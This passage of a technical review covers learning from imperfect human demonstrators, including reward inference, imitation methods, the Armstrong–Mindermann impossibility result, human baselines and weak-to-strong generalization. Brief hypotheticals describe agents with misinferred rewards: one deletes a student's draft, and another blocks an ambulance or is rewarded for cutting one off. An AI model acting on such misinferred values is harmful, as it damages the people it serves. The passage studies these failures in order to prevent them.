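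In a test on grid mazes, IRLEED's policies received 30.3% more reward on average than those of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which can do only as well as the average demonstrator. But Beliaev and Pedarsani drew the simulated demonstrators' deviations from the true reward at random around zero, so they tended to cancel out. People who learned to drive in the same place may share a deviation, and IRLEED would then treat it as part of the true reward.

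The next table shows results on Lunar Lander with three simulated demonstrators and no practice in the game. Scores are relative to the best demonstrator in each set. IQ-Learn is an inverse method that treats all demonstrators as the same expert.

| Demonstrators' errors | IQ-Learn | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and biased | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Biased only | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
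| Random only | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all three flawed sets, but better demonstrators still led to a better policy. The learned policy earned about 229 points in the first row, where the best demonstrator earned 171, and about 271 in the last row, where the best demonstrator earned 277.

IRLEED could also use human data that were useless by themselves. Recordings of people playing the Atari games Space Invaders and Qbert differed in colour and frame rate from the versions used for training, and every method did badly when trained on them alone. When Beliaev and Pedarsani added them to recordings of an expert program, IRLEED's score rose from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. IQ-Learn hardly improved, and ILEED got worse at Qbert.

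These methods require knowing who made each recording. When Sagheb and Losey tested a simplified ILEED without this information, its policy scored less than half as much as plain cloning in a simulated road junction, but slightly better than cloning on the can task.

Knowing exactly how skilled people are would help a lot. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) trained agents using four simulated teachers, who compared pairs of runs and were each reliable only about certain runs. Sending each comparison to the teacher most reliable about it, instead of one at random, raised the reward in a walking task from 259 to 890. The program was given the teachers' true reliability, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people.

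### Copying what a person may have meant

All the methods described so far choose among recorded actions. Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, can also choose an unrecorded action if it is close to a recorded one. It assumes that everyone is trying to demonstrate the same fairly simple policy and that their errors make it look more complicated.

For each recorded action a, the method considers every action a′ within a distance Δ. It then minimises

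L = −Σ p(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s)

The sum covers all the nearby actions for every recorded state. π is the policy in training, and p is π restricted to the nearby actions and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy concentrates its probability on one action within the permitted distance, whether or not that is the recorded action. Since a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar states, the loss favours steady behaviour.

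Suppose three people choose steering angles of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in almost identical situations. With Δ = 0.2, the permitted ranges are 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.7. The policy can use a single angle, because any angle between 0.3 and 0.5 fits all three ranges. With Δ = 0.04, the ranges no longer overlap, and the policy has to reproduce the variation. With Δ = 0, Counter-BC is ordinary behavior cloning.

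Sagheb and Losey had 20 people use a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey. The participants sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. The researchers trained policies on 10 to 160 seconds of the combined recordings, repeating the training and testing 50 times for each method. Their method, Counter-BC, hit the puck significantly more often than plain behaviour cloning and two other methods designed for imperfect demonstrations. In a simulated car race, it drove about 25 times as far as cloning, mostly because cloning did so badly.

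One rival method, BCND, occasionally outperformed Counter-BC when a simulated demonstrator usually chose the best action and sometimes a random one. BCND concentrates on the most common action, which in that case was the right one. Counter-BC does better when nearly every action is slightly wrong.

Setting Δ requires outside information, namely a rough idea of how large people's errors are. With actions scaled to a maximum size of 1, Sagheb and Losey recommend about 0.2 for skilled demonstrators and up to 0.5 for beginners. If Δ is much too large, the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than plain cloning. When there are two good ways to grasp a mug, Counter-BC will probably learn only one, which is often fine. But if some people are trying to lift the mug and others to push it away, Counter-BC will probably learn only one of the two tasks.

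A bias that all the demonstrators share also remains uncorrected. If all three people steer 0.3 too far to the left, their ranges still overlap, and the policy steers to the left with high confidence. An action that the joystick could not produce may also lie outside every range.

### Going beyond the best demonstration

If we know which demonstrations are better, we can try to learn what makes them better and then do more of it. Brown and colleagues built T-REX on this idea in 2019. It trains a neural network to predict a reward for each state and adds these up to give a total R for each run. For every pair of runs with a known ranking, the loss is

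L = −log [ e^R(better) / (e^R(better) + e^R(worse)) ]

If the network gives the better run 5 points and the worse one 3, it assigns an 88% probability to the correct ranking, and the loss is 0.13. If it reverses the two scores, the loss is 2.13. A reinforcement learning program then looks for a policy that maximizes the predicted reward, and this policy is not limited to what the demonstrators achieved.

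The learned reward can also be wrong beyond the range of the data. Suppose three recordings show a car at 40, 50 and 60 km/h, and a person ranks the faster ones higher. A reward that rises with speed fits every comparison. It may correctly rate 70 km/h above 60, but it rates 150 km/h higher still, and nobody has ranked a run at that speed. In tests by Shah and colleagues, T-REX scored 1,335 with a simulated hopping robot whose demonstrations averaged 858, but only 20 with a walking robot whose demonstrations averaged 891.

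T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations, but D-REX (2020) generates a ranking automatically. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then runs that policy with increasingly frequent random actions, for example in 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of steps. It assumes that runs get worse as the noise increases, so it ranks them from least to most noisy and trains a reward on that ranking as T-REX does.

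D-REX replaces the human judge with the assumption that a clone of the demonstrator is better than chance and that randomness makes it worse. If a driver always freezes beside a truck, a clone that sometimes acts at random may get past it. D-REX would still rank the noisy run lower, and the reward it learns would favour freezing. A bad habit is less harmful if it still beats random behaviour, because the ranking is then correct even though the demonstrations are poor.

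Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, criticise D-REX's reward estimates as inaccurate in unfamiliar states. Their method, REPRESENT, borrows from SSRR, a successor to D-REX. SSRR fits an S-shaped curve to performance at different noise levels and uses it to score each run rather than only rank the runs. REPRESENT then splits the reward into a part that everyone shares and a part for each person's style. In one test, people used a robot arm to move a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. Ideally, the shared part would value getting the kettle to the right burner, and the other parts would value the two ways of moving it. Like IRLEED, REPRESENT needs to know who made each recording.

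### Doing better on every measure

Shah and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's 1956 theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing a difficult decision often settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best one. A beginner may be happy with any landing that does not destroy the spacecraft. If so, her recordings are good evidence of what she would accept but weak evidence of the best way to land.

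Their method, MinSubFI, tries to produce runs that beat each demonstration on every one of a list of costs, such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. For each cost f, the remaining shortfall is

max(0, α [f(agent) − f(person)] + 1)

The shortfall is zero when the agent's cost is lower than the person's by at least 1/α. Suppose α is 5 for both costs, and a person lands 0.4 units from the pad's centre with a rotation of 0.3. An agent that lands 0.1 units away with a rotation of 0.1 has no shortfall. If its rotation were 0.5, the shortfall would be 5 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.

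If the agent does better than the person on every measure, she should prefer its run however she weighs them, so the agent does not need to learn her priorities. A poor demonstration also stops affecting the training once the agent has clearly beaten it, while better demonstrations continue to have an effect.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander with demonstrations from a program and from people.

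| Method | Score with program's demonstrations | Score with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators' average | 113 | 173 |
| Behaviour cloning | 164 | −75 |
| T-REX | −171 | −569 |
| T-REX with the listed costs | 195 | −310 |
| GAIL | 256 | −254 |
| MinSubFI, recordings only | 268 | −25 |
| MinSubFI with practice | 268 | 193 |
| MinSubFI with learned costs | −269 | −487 |

With human demonstrations, the only method to beat the average demonstrator was the version of MinSubFI that practised in the game and used the listed costs. It won by 20 points but stayed well below the best human score of 303. Two other versions of MinSubFI scored 6 and −76. The averages come from three training runs per method. Most of the methods that fell short of the human average had beaten the program's average, so success with simulated demonstrators is weak evidence of success with people.

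The list of costs supplies a lot of outside information, because penalizing distance from the pad, speed and tilt covers much of what a good landing requires. When MinSubFI had to learn its costs from preferences, it failed with both sets of demonstrations in this game, although it did well in several others. However, requiring improvement on every listed cost guards against one of T-REX's weaknesses. In a pole-balancing task, T-REX kept the pole upright almost perfectly, but the cart moved from side to side much more than in the demonstrations.

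### How a model can outperform everyone it copies

Plain imitation can also produce a policy that is better than any of its demonstrators, without rankings or a list of costs. Suppose five drivers face a choice between two actions, and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong. A majority vote is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 84%

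Suppose five drivers are each right 70% of the time, and all five misjudge the same 30% of situations, such as those with a truck alongside. Their majority vote is also right 70% of the time, because no driver gets the other situations right. Voting can even be less accurate than a single driver. If each driver independently has only a 40% chance of being right in some difficult situation, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

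A cloned policy can implement such a vote by itself, because its probabilities approximate the shares of people who chose each action. If three out of five moved left, it moves left with a probability of 60%. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model which samples its actions from these averaged probabilities cannot beat the best demonstrator when everyone contributes equally in every situation, because its expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards.

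That changes when the model chooses its most probable action more often. The usual method is to lower the temperature τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the 60% stays the same. At 0.5 it becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and at 0.1 it is about 98%. Close to zero, the model almost always takes the majority's action. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model outperforms its best demonstrator.

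One demonstrator can be enough. If that person makes only random slips, the right action is the most common one in each state, and sampling at a low temperature removes the slips. People with different specialities can also make up for gaps in each other's knowledge. Suppose three drivers each know a different third of the situations and choose at random among three actions elsewhere. In any situation, the driver who knows the answer picks the right action, and the other two each pick it a third of the time. The right action gets 56% of the choices on average, and each wrong one gets 22%. The two guessers usually don't outvote the expert because they rarely make the same mistake.

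### Chess players rated 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500

Zhang and colleagues tested this on human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in written game records. The training text did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, and the results were used to rate it on the same scale as the players.

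| Highest rating in the training games | Rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| 1,300 | about 1,500 |
| 1,500 | no significant gain over 1,500 |

The first model outplayed its best teachers by about 500 points and the second by about 200. As predicted, neither model outplayed its teachers at a temperature of 1. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a small share of positions. A weak player often plays reasonably until one bad blunder, and the vote avoids that blunder if others would not have made it.

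Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. Later results count against another possible explanation, that models of this size cannot get much beyond 1,500 without a view of the board. *CHSM8*, a chess model presented in 2026, was 363 Elo points stronger than the model capped at 1,500, but only 166 points stronger than Chess-GPT, a model of the same size and format without that cap. Chess-GPT was therefore almost 200 points stronger than the capped model. The comparison is indirect and the two models' training differed in other ways, but it suggests that voting among weaker players did not make up for the lack of data from stronger ones.

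Lowering the sampling temperature can greatly improve a model without making it better than its teachers. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), doing so raised one chess model's strength by 361 Elo points. Some of any such gain comes from removing random moves that the model itself introduced. A test of whether a model surpasses its demonstrators should therefore compare it with them, as Zhang and colleagues did, rather than with the same model at a higher temperature.

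### Mistakes that many people share

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed up the chess work using invented facts, so that they could control what each simulated expert knew. They trained the language model GPT-2 on the experts' paragraphs about fictional people and places. When each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but was about as accurate as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

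This is possible because the errors were independent and spread over many wrong answers. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer. If the other 80 are divided evenly among ten wrong answers, each of those gets eight votes. But if 30 of them believe the same myth and answer accordingly, that answer wins by 30 votes to 20, and adding more experts of the same kind makes that result more certain.

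Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often do share misconceptions. A model can still learn the right answer if the people who know a subject write about it more than the people who don't. Suppose one lawyer and nine laypeople discuss a legal question, and all nine believe the same myth. If everyone writes one comment, the myth wins by nine to one. If the lawyer writes twenty comments and each layperson writes one, the right answer wins by 20 to 9. In general, for two experts a and b, the model can beat both only if

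E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well each expert answers a question, and g is each expert's share of the training data on that question. The condition requires the better expert on a question to supply more of the data, on average. In the experiments, models reached high accuracy this way even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts, if there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

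The same effect could help with driving data. The driver in the highway example avoids roads with large trucks, which leaves a gap in her own recordings. In data pooled from many drivers, her avoidance would help, because the recordings beside trucks would come mainly from people who are comfortable there. That advantage would disappear if every driver had to record the same number of hours on every kind of road. The effect also wouldn't help if the drivers most comfortable beside trucks were overconfident and all followed too closely.

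A model may also answer questions that no single expert could, by combining what different experts know. A vote among the experts cannot produce such an answer, because none of them has it. For example, if one person knows which city a writer was born in and another knows which country that city is in, a model trained on both may be able to name the writer's country of birth. Abreu and colleagues argue that this depends on the model learning reusable facts instead of memorising whole answers.

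## What human behaviour can show about correct behaviour

Every method for learning from uneven demonstrators needed information that the recordings did not contain, such as a ranking, a list of costs, or an assumption that people's mistakes are independent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is unavoidable. Even a perfect record of what a person does in every situation does not show what she wants unless we assume something about how well her actions serve her goals.

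### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each state, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and confusion. An observer sees only the policy, so any planner and reward function that together produce it fit the evidence.

Take a driver who always moves right when an ambulance comes up behind her, and whose only alternative is to stay in lane.

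| Planner | Reward for moving right | Reward for staying | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | move right |
| Choose the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | move right |
| Move right whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | move right |

An agent that wants to give the driver what she values would pull over if it believed the first explanation, block the ambulance if it believed the second, and have no preference if it believed the third. More recordings cannot help it decide, because all three explanations always predict the same behaviour. This problem is worse than the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, where many rewards explain the same optimal behaviour, because watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve most of that ambiguity.

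The agent cannot protect itself by hedging either. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, it can lose at most 2 points on one choice. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1 point, and no other rule guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, for any policy there is some reward function that makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

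When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of the planner and reward. They argue that choosing the simplest pair does not identify the right planner and reward.

The first step is a proof that each of the three strange pairs in the table is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the strange pairs. To get the third pair, for example, the program puts the policy inside the planner and sets all rewards to zero. The proof has to assume a programming language in which these instructions are short, because someone could always invent a language that expresses the right pair in a single character.

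The second step is the claim that the right pair is much longer than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A realistic planner would have to include a huge amount of detail about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is irrational also differ between cultures, and some people change theirs after hearing the other side's argument. Any particular division of behaviour into goals and errors therefore seems to include information that the behaviour does not.

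A serious objection to this step is that the right pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if goals and biases actually produce it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a strange pair only ten bits longer than the right one would start out about 1,000 times less probable. The kind of argument used in this step would also count against physics, because a "law" that lists everything that ever happens fits the data as well as real laws do. However, physicists can test their theories by prediction, whereas predicting the driver's actions perfectly would not rule out any of the three rows of the table.

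The objection is much weaker against the explanation in the second row, which negates both the right planner and the right reward. Negating them makes the explanation at most a few bits more complex. That is a weak reason to reject it, given that an agent trained on the negated reward would pursue the exact opposite of what people want.

### What modest assumptions restore

People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for a minimal set of them.

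Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested what such assumptions can achieve. They trained a neural network to imitate a demonstrator's planner, assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the reward is already known in some of the tasks.

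Knowing the driver's rewards in other situations would settle the ambulance example. If we know that she wants to avoid a wall and see her steer away from it, she is not choosing the action with the lower reward. If we know that she wants to park and see her steer towards a parking space, she is not ignoring the reward either. If she plans the same way near ambulances, only the first row of the table fits her behaviour.

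Shah and colleagues used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in grid mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half also chose their actions with random noise. The researchers inferred a reward from each demonstrator's behaviour, used it to plan, and measured what the plan earned as a share of the highest possible reward.

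| Assumption about the demonstrator | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisy, but better actions are more likely | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from scratch, no known rewards | 2.6% |
| Planner learned, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |

The 2.6% result is what we would expect from the impossibility argument. With 8,000 demonstrations but no assumption about the demonstrators' competence, the method learned almost nothing useful. Starting the same network from an optimal planner raised the result to 86.4%, even though many of the demonstrators were far from optimal.

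Learning the planner introduced error, because a neural network plans only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning program reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. That was true for the demonstrators without random noise. With a purely noisy demonstrator, however, the exact program reached only 8.7%, while both learned planners reached about 91%.

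These results show that fairly weak assumptions can make a lot of inference possible again when they are true. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is the most likely to fail, and Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, an accurate model of how the driver plans on quiet roads might be wrong when the driver is beside a truck.

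### How much noise to expect

Most inverse methods avoid the impossibility result by assuming the Boltzmann model, the formula that IRLEED used for each demonstrator, in which an action's probability is proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a))

In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) explains that an infinite β describes a person who chooses optimally and a β of zero describes one who chooses completely at random.

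With two actions, the formula can be turned around to infer the difference between their Q-values. If the person chooses the first action with probability p,

Q(first) − Q(second) = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

A driver who moves right for ambulances 88% of the time seems to value moving right 2 points more than staying if β is 1. The same behaviour implies a difference of 1 point if β is 2, and 4 points if β is 0.5. The preferred action is the same each time, so assuming the wrong β is harmless as long as the agent faces the same choice. But if broken glass on the road lowers the value of moving right by 1.5 points, an agent that has inferred a difference of 1 point will stay in front of the ambulance, while one that has inferred the correct difference of 2 will still move right.

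An agent that assumes the driver is perfect would learn that ambulances do not matter, because a perfect driver who sometimes stays and sometimes moves right must regard the two as equally good. In Shah and colleagues' tests, treating a noisy demonstrator as optimal reduced the result from 90.7% of the possible reward to 8.5%. Treating an optimal demonstrator as noisy reduced it much less, from 87.3% to 73.9%. It is therefore safer to assume some noise when we don't know how noisy a person is.

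### When a bias looks like noise

People's errors also depend on the situation. Suppose staying in lane beside a truck is worth 2 points more than moving left, and an agent always assumes a β of 1. The table compares a driver who fits this assumption with two who do not.

| Driver beside a truck | How often she stays | Inferred advantage of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true values, β = 1 | 88% | 2 |
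| Knows the true values but is flustered, β = 0.2 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Overestimates the danger of staying by 3 points, β = 1 | 27% | −1 |

The flustered driver cares just as much about staying in lane, but she does it badly, so the agent concludes that it hardly matters. This is a serious weakness when learning from people in difficult situations, which are often the most important ones. Lerner proposes replacing the single β with one that varies by state. In this model, one person's behaviour is not enough to separate her skill from her values, so the method needs several people who share a goal but are skilled in different states. Lerner's only result is a preliminary test on simulated agents built to follow the model.

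The third driver poses a different problem because the agent infers a value with the wrong sign. In the Boltzmann model, noise can lower the frequency of the better action towards 50%, but it can never make the worse action more common. The agent therefore treats her bias as a preference, and more recordings only make it more certain.

Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this distinction precise. They proved that inference with the Boltzmann model still identifies the best actions if the person's most frequent action in every state is a best one. The first two drivers meet this condition and the third does not. They also found that standard models are not robust to errors about how far ahead a person looks or how her actions change the world. In a 2024 follow-up, they showed that even mild errors of this sort can produce large errors in the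 inferred reward.

Correcting for a bias helps only if the person actually has that bias. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that assumes people overvalue short-term rewards might instead infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

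In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Hong, Bhatia and Dragan studied how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. They constructed tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. The formula for two actions shows one way this can happen. If a person's choice goes from 99.9% to 99.99% consistent, the inferred difference in reward at a β of 1 rises from 6.9 to 9.2, and it grows without limit as consistency approaches 100%. However, they also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Under those conditions, a better model of people guarantees a better bound on the reward error, so work on human biases is worthwhile even if no model is ever perfect.

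### How an irrational choice can reveal more

A known bias can even make a person's behaviour more informative about her preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example in *Human irrationality* (2021) of a person who could try for one of two rewards but would risk falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer who began with odds of 50:50 on which she prefers still has those odds after watching her. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows of her bias learns which one she prefers.

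The agent has to know that the demonstrator is an optimist. If it assumes she is rational, it will conclude that the hole is less dangerous than it looks or that the reward is enormous. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random noise can be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and relying on prior beliefs. An observer therefore learns more from irrational behaviour only if it already has a good model of the irrationality, and in the driving examples it cannot get that model from the demonstrations alone.

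### Declaring how far from optimal each person is

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model of human error with a stated upper limit ε, for each demonstrator, on how much less reward that person earns than the best possible policy. The method makes no assumption about why the person falls short. It keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. These functions form the feasible reward set.

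A limit of 0.1 means nothing until rewards have a scale, so Kim and colleagues require all rewards to be at least zero and to add up to 1. In a choice between moving right and staying, the advantage of moving right can then range from −1 to 1. Suppose the true advantage is 0.4. Ana moves right 80% of the time, and her declared limit on average loss is 0.1. If moving right is better by g, she loses 0.2g on average by staying one time in five, so g can be at most 0.5. If staying is better by g, she loses 0.8g on average, so g can be at most 0.125. Ben moves right 30% of the time, and his limit is 0.3.

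| Demonstrations and limits | Possible advantage of moving right |
|---|---|
| Ana, limit 0.1 | −0.125 to 0.5 |
| Ben, limit 0.3 | −1 to 0.43 |
| Both | −0.125 to 0.43 |
| Both, with Ben's limit wrongly set at 0.1 | −0.125 to 0.14 |

Ben usually makes the wrong choice, but his choices still narrow the range. If moving right were worth much more than staying, his mistakes would lose more value than his limit allows. This inference depends on the declared limit. A Boltzmann model would instead treat his behaviour as evidence that staying is better. Kim and colleagues give a two-action case where one demonstrator is nearly perfect and many others always choose the worse action. The Boltzmann fit then ranks the worse action higher, whereas the feasible set stays close to the truth because the good demonstrator's limit is tight.

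Adding a demonstrator can never widen the set. It is sure to narrow the set if the new person spends time in situations that nobody has covered and has a small enough limit. By Kim and colleagues' sufficient condition, if the existing recordings cover 100 state-action pairs and the new person spends 20% of her time outside them, any limit below 0.2/100, or 0.002, is enough. This figure is small because the total reward of 1 is spread over so many pairs.

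A set of rewards is not enough to determine what an agent should do, and this set always includes a useless reward that is the same for everything and so fits any recording. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the demonstrators beat a deliberately poor baseline policy by the largest average margin. With a coin toss as the baseline for Ana and Ben, this method gives an advantage of 0.43, close to the true 0.4.

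### What happens if the declared level is wrong

A limit that is too high is safe but uninformative. If Ben's limit were 0.7, his recordings would rule out nothing, because he could not lose more than 0.7 even if moving right had the largest possible advantage.

A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward. In the last row of the table, Ben's limit implies that he is as good as Ana, and the range no longer includes the true advantage of 0.4. The agent would choose 0.14 instead and underestimate the importance of pulling over. It would not detect the error, because a reward that values everything equally satisfies any limits, so the set of possible rewards is never empty. Kim and colleagues' guarantees all assume that no limit is too low. Their guarantee for groups without a near-optimal demonstrator also requires some limits to be close to the demonstrators' real shortfall, so a generous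 safety margin weakens it.

In the main experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid of 400 cells with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how much worse than optimal the best route appeared under the inferred reward. With one demonstrator, this error was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for a Boltzmann method. With 20 demonstrators, it fell to 0.043 for their method but was still 0.550 for the Boltzmann method. The pooled data contained every shortcut, but at each one 19 of the 20 demonstrators went the wrong way.

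They also trained a language model on arithmetic tasks with five simulated demonstrators, each competent with one tool. The model preferred a fully correct answer to one that used a single wrong tool 64% of the time when trained with one demonstrator and 75% when trained with all five. The Boltzmann method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

Both experiments set the limit at 0.1 for everyone and never varied it, so they do not measure the effect of a wrong limit. Where the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This is sensible, but it requires a measure of performance that does not depend on the inferred reward. The declared limit is also a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it relies on someone's assurance about the driver to rule out that she is anti-rational.

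### How often experts agree

Vouching for a person requires comparing her work with a standard, which in many professions is the opinion of other experts. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) gives a measure of how reliable that standard is. Professionals in 44 occupations, averaging 14 years' experience, prepared tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering design. Other experts from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

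Two experts who judged the same comparison agreed about 71% of the time. If each comparison is a choice between two options with one right answer, and experts err independently and equally often, each expert would be right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. But some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste rather than error, in which case 82% is too low. It could also be too high, because experts who share a mistaken convention will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

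An automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. That makes the grader a reasonable substitute for a second expert, but agreement doesn't show that the grader or the experts are right.

In the original study, graders rated the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in just under half of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. With results like these, a professional's work is no longer an upper limit for training or testing. However, the 70.9% figure does not measure how often the model's work is correct, because graders were asked which work was better, and both could contain the same error.

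### What a human baseline has to specify

"Human-level" is an unclear standard unless it is defined by which people were tested and under what conditions. For *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used in tests of AI models. They argue that existing baselines are often not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims that a model outperforms people. Their checklist covers how researchers choose and recruit participants, whether people and models answer the same questions under comparable conditions, and how researchers report uncertainty.

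A comparison between a model and people can be inconclusive just because the human sample is small. If people succeed in 24 of 30 attempts, their observed success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. A model that scores 88% might therefore be better than people or slightly worse.

A human baseline depends just as much on which people are measured and under what conditions. For a road full of trucks, professional truck drivers would be a more relevant baseline than drivers who avoid trucks, but a car company that wants to claim human-level driving has an incentive to choose the easier comparison.

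### Students that are more capable than their teachers

If people are no longer a ceiling, can they still train a more capable system? Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied an analogy in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model on a task, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, errors included. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

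(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student would have scored 90% with correct labels, the student has recovered half of the gap.

When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. Adding a training term that rewarded it for keeping its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies use human feedback.

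The student can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. It has trouble fitting the teacher's errors if they follow no pattern it can represent. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur turned this into a bound in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). For tasks that involve predicting a number, and under conditions that include the student being able to represent the correct answer,

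student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The teacher's error, the student's error and the student's disagreement with the teacher are all average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the trained student still differs from the teacher by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. If the student fits the teacher perfectly, the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

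A driver's random slips are hard to fit, so a stronger learner will tend to smooth them out. But if the driver consistently ignores trucks, a capable learner can copy that error exactly, because the rule is simple. More capability may even make this problem worse, because a more flexible learner can fit more complicated patterns of error.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a later approach that uses no human labels, Wen and colleagues had a model search for labels that were logically consistent and that it could predict from one another. On tests of checking mathematics and recognising common misconceptions, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones. For judging how helpful a chatbot's answers are, it worked better than training on labels from crowdworkers. But the method can bring out only concepts the model already has. It failed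 to recover an arbitrary personal preference for poems that mention the sun, because that preference did not stand out among the model's existing concepts.

### With and without an independent check

Researchers could calculate these results because they had the correct labels, which they hid from the student. Outside an experiment, the task determines whether anyone can tell that a student has surpassed its teacher.

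Some tasks have a check that does not depend on the demonstrator's judgement, such as whether a plug is in its socket, whether a program passes its tests, or whether a computer can verify each step of a formal proof. For these tasks, demonstrations only need to bring the learner close enough to success that it can improve through practice, as with the robot arms that started from 20 or 30 recordings. Practice can correct even a mistake that every demonstrator makes, because the mistake lowers the measured result. Such checks are reliable only for what they measure. Lap time, for example, does not measure whether a driver endangered others, so training on it alone could reward cutting off an ambulance.

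For other tasks, such as judging whether a legal argument is persuasive or a car's behaviour is considerate, people provide both the training data and the test. Suppose the demonstrators and the graders all misjudge the same 10% of cases. A learner that copies their mistakes scores 100%, while one that gets every case right scores 90%. Anyone who relies on the scores will choose the wrong learner, and collecting more demonstrations or grades of the same kind will only make that choice look safer.

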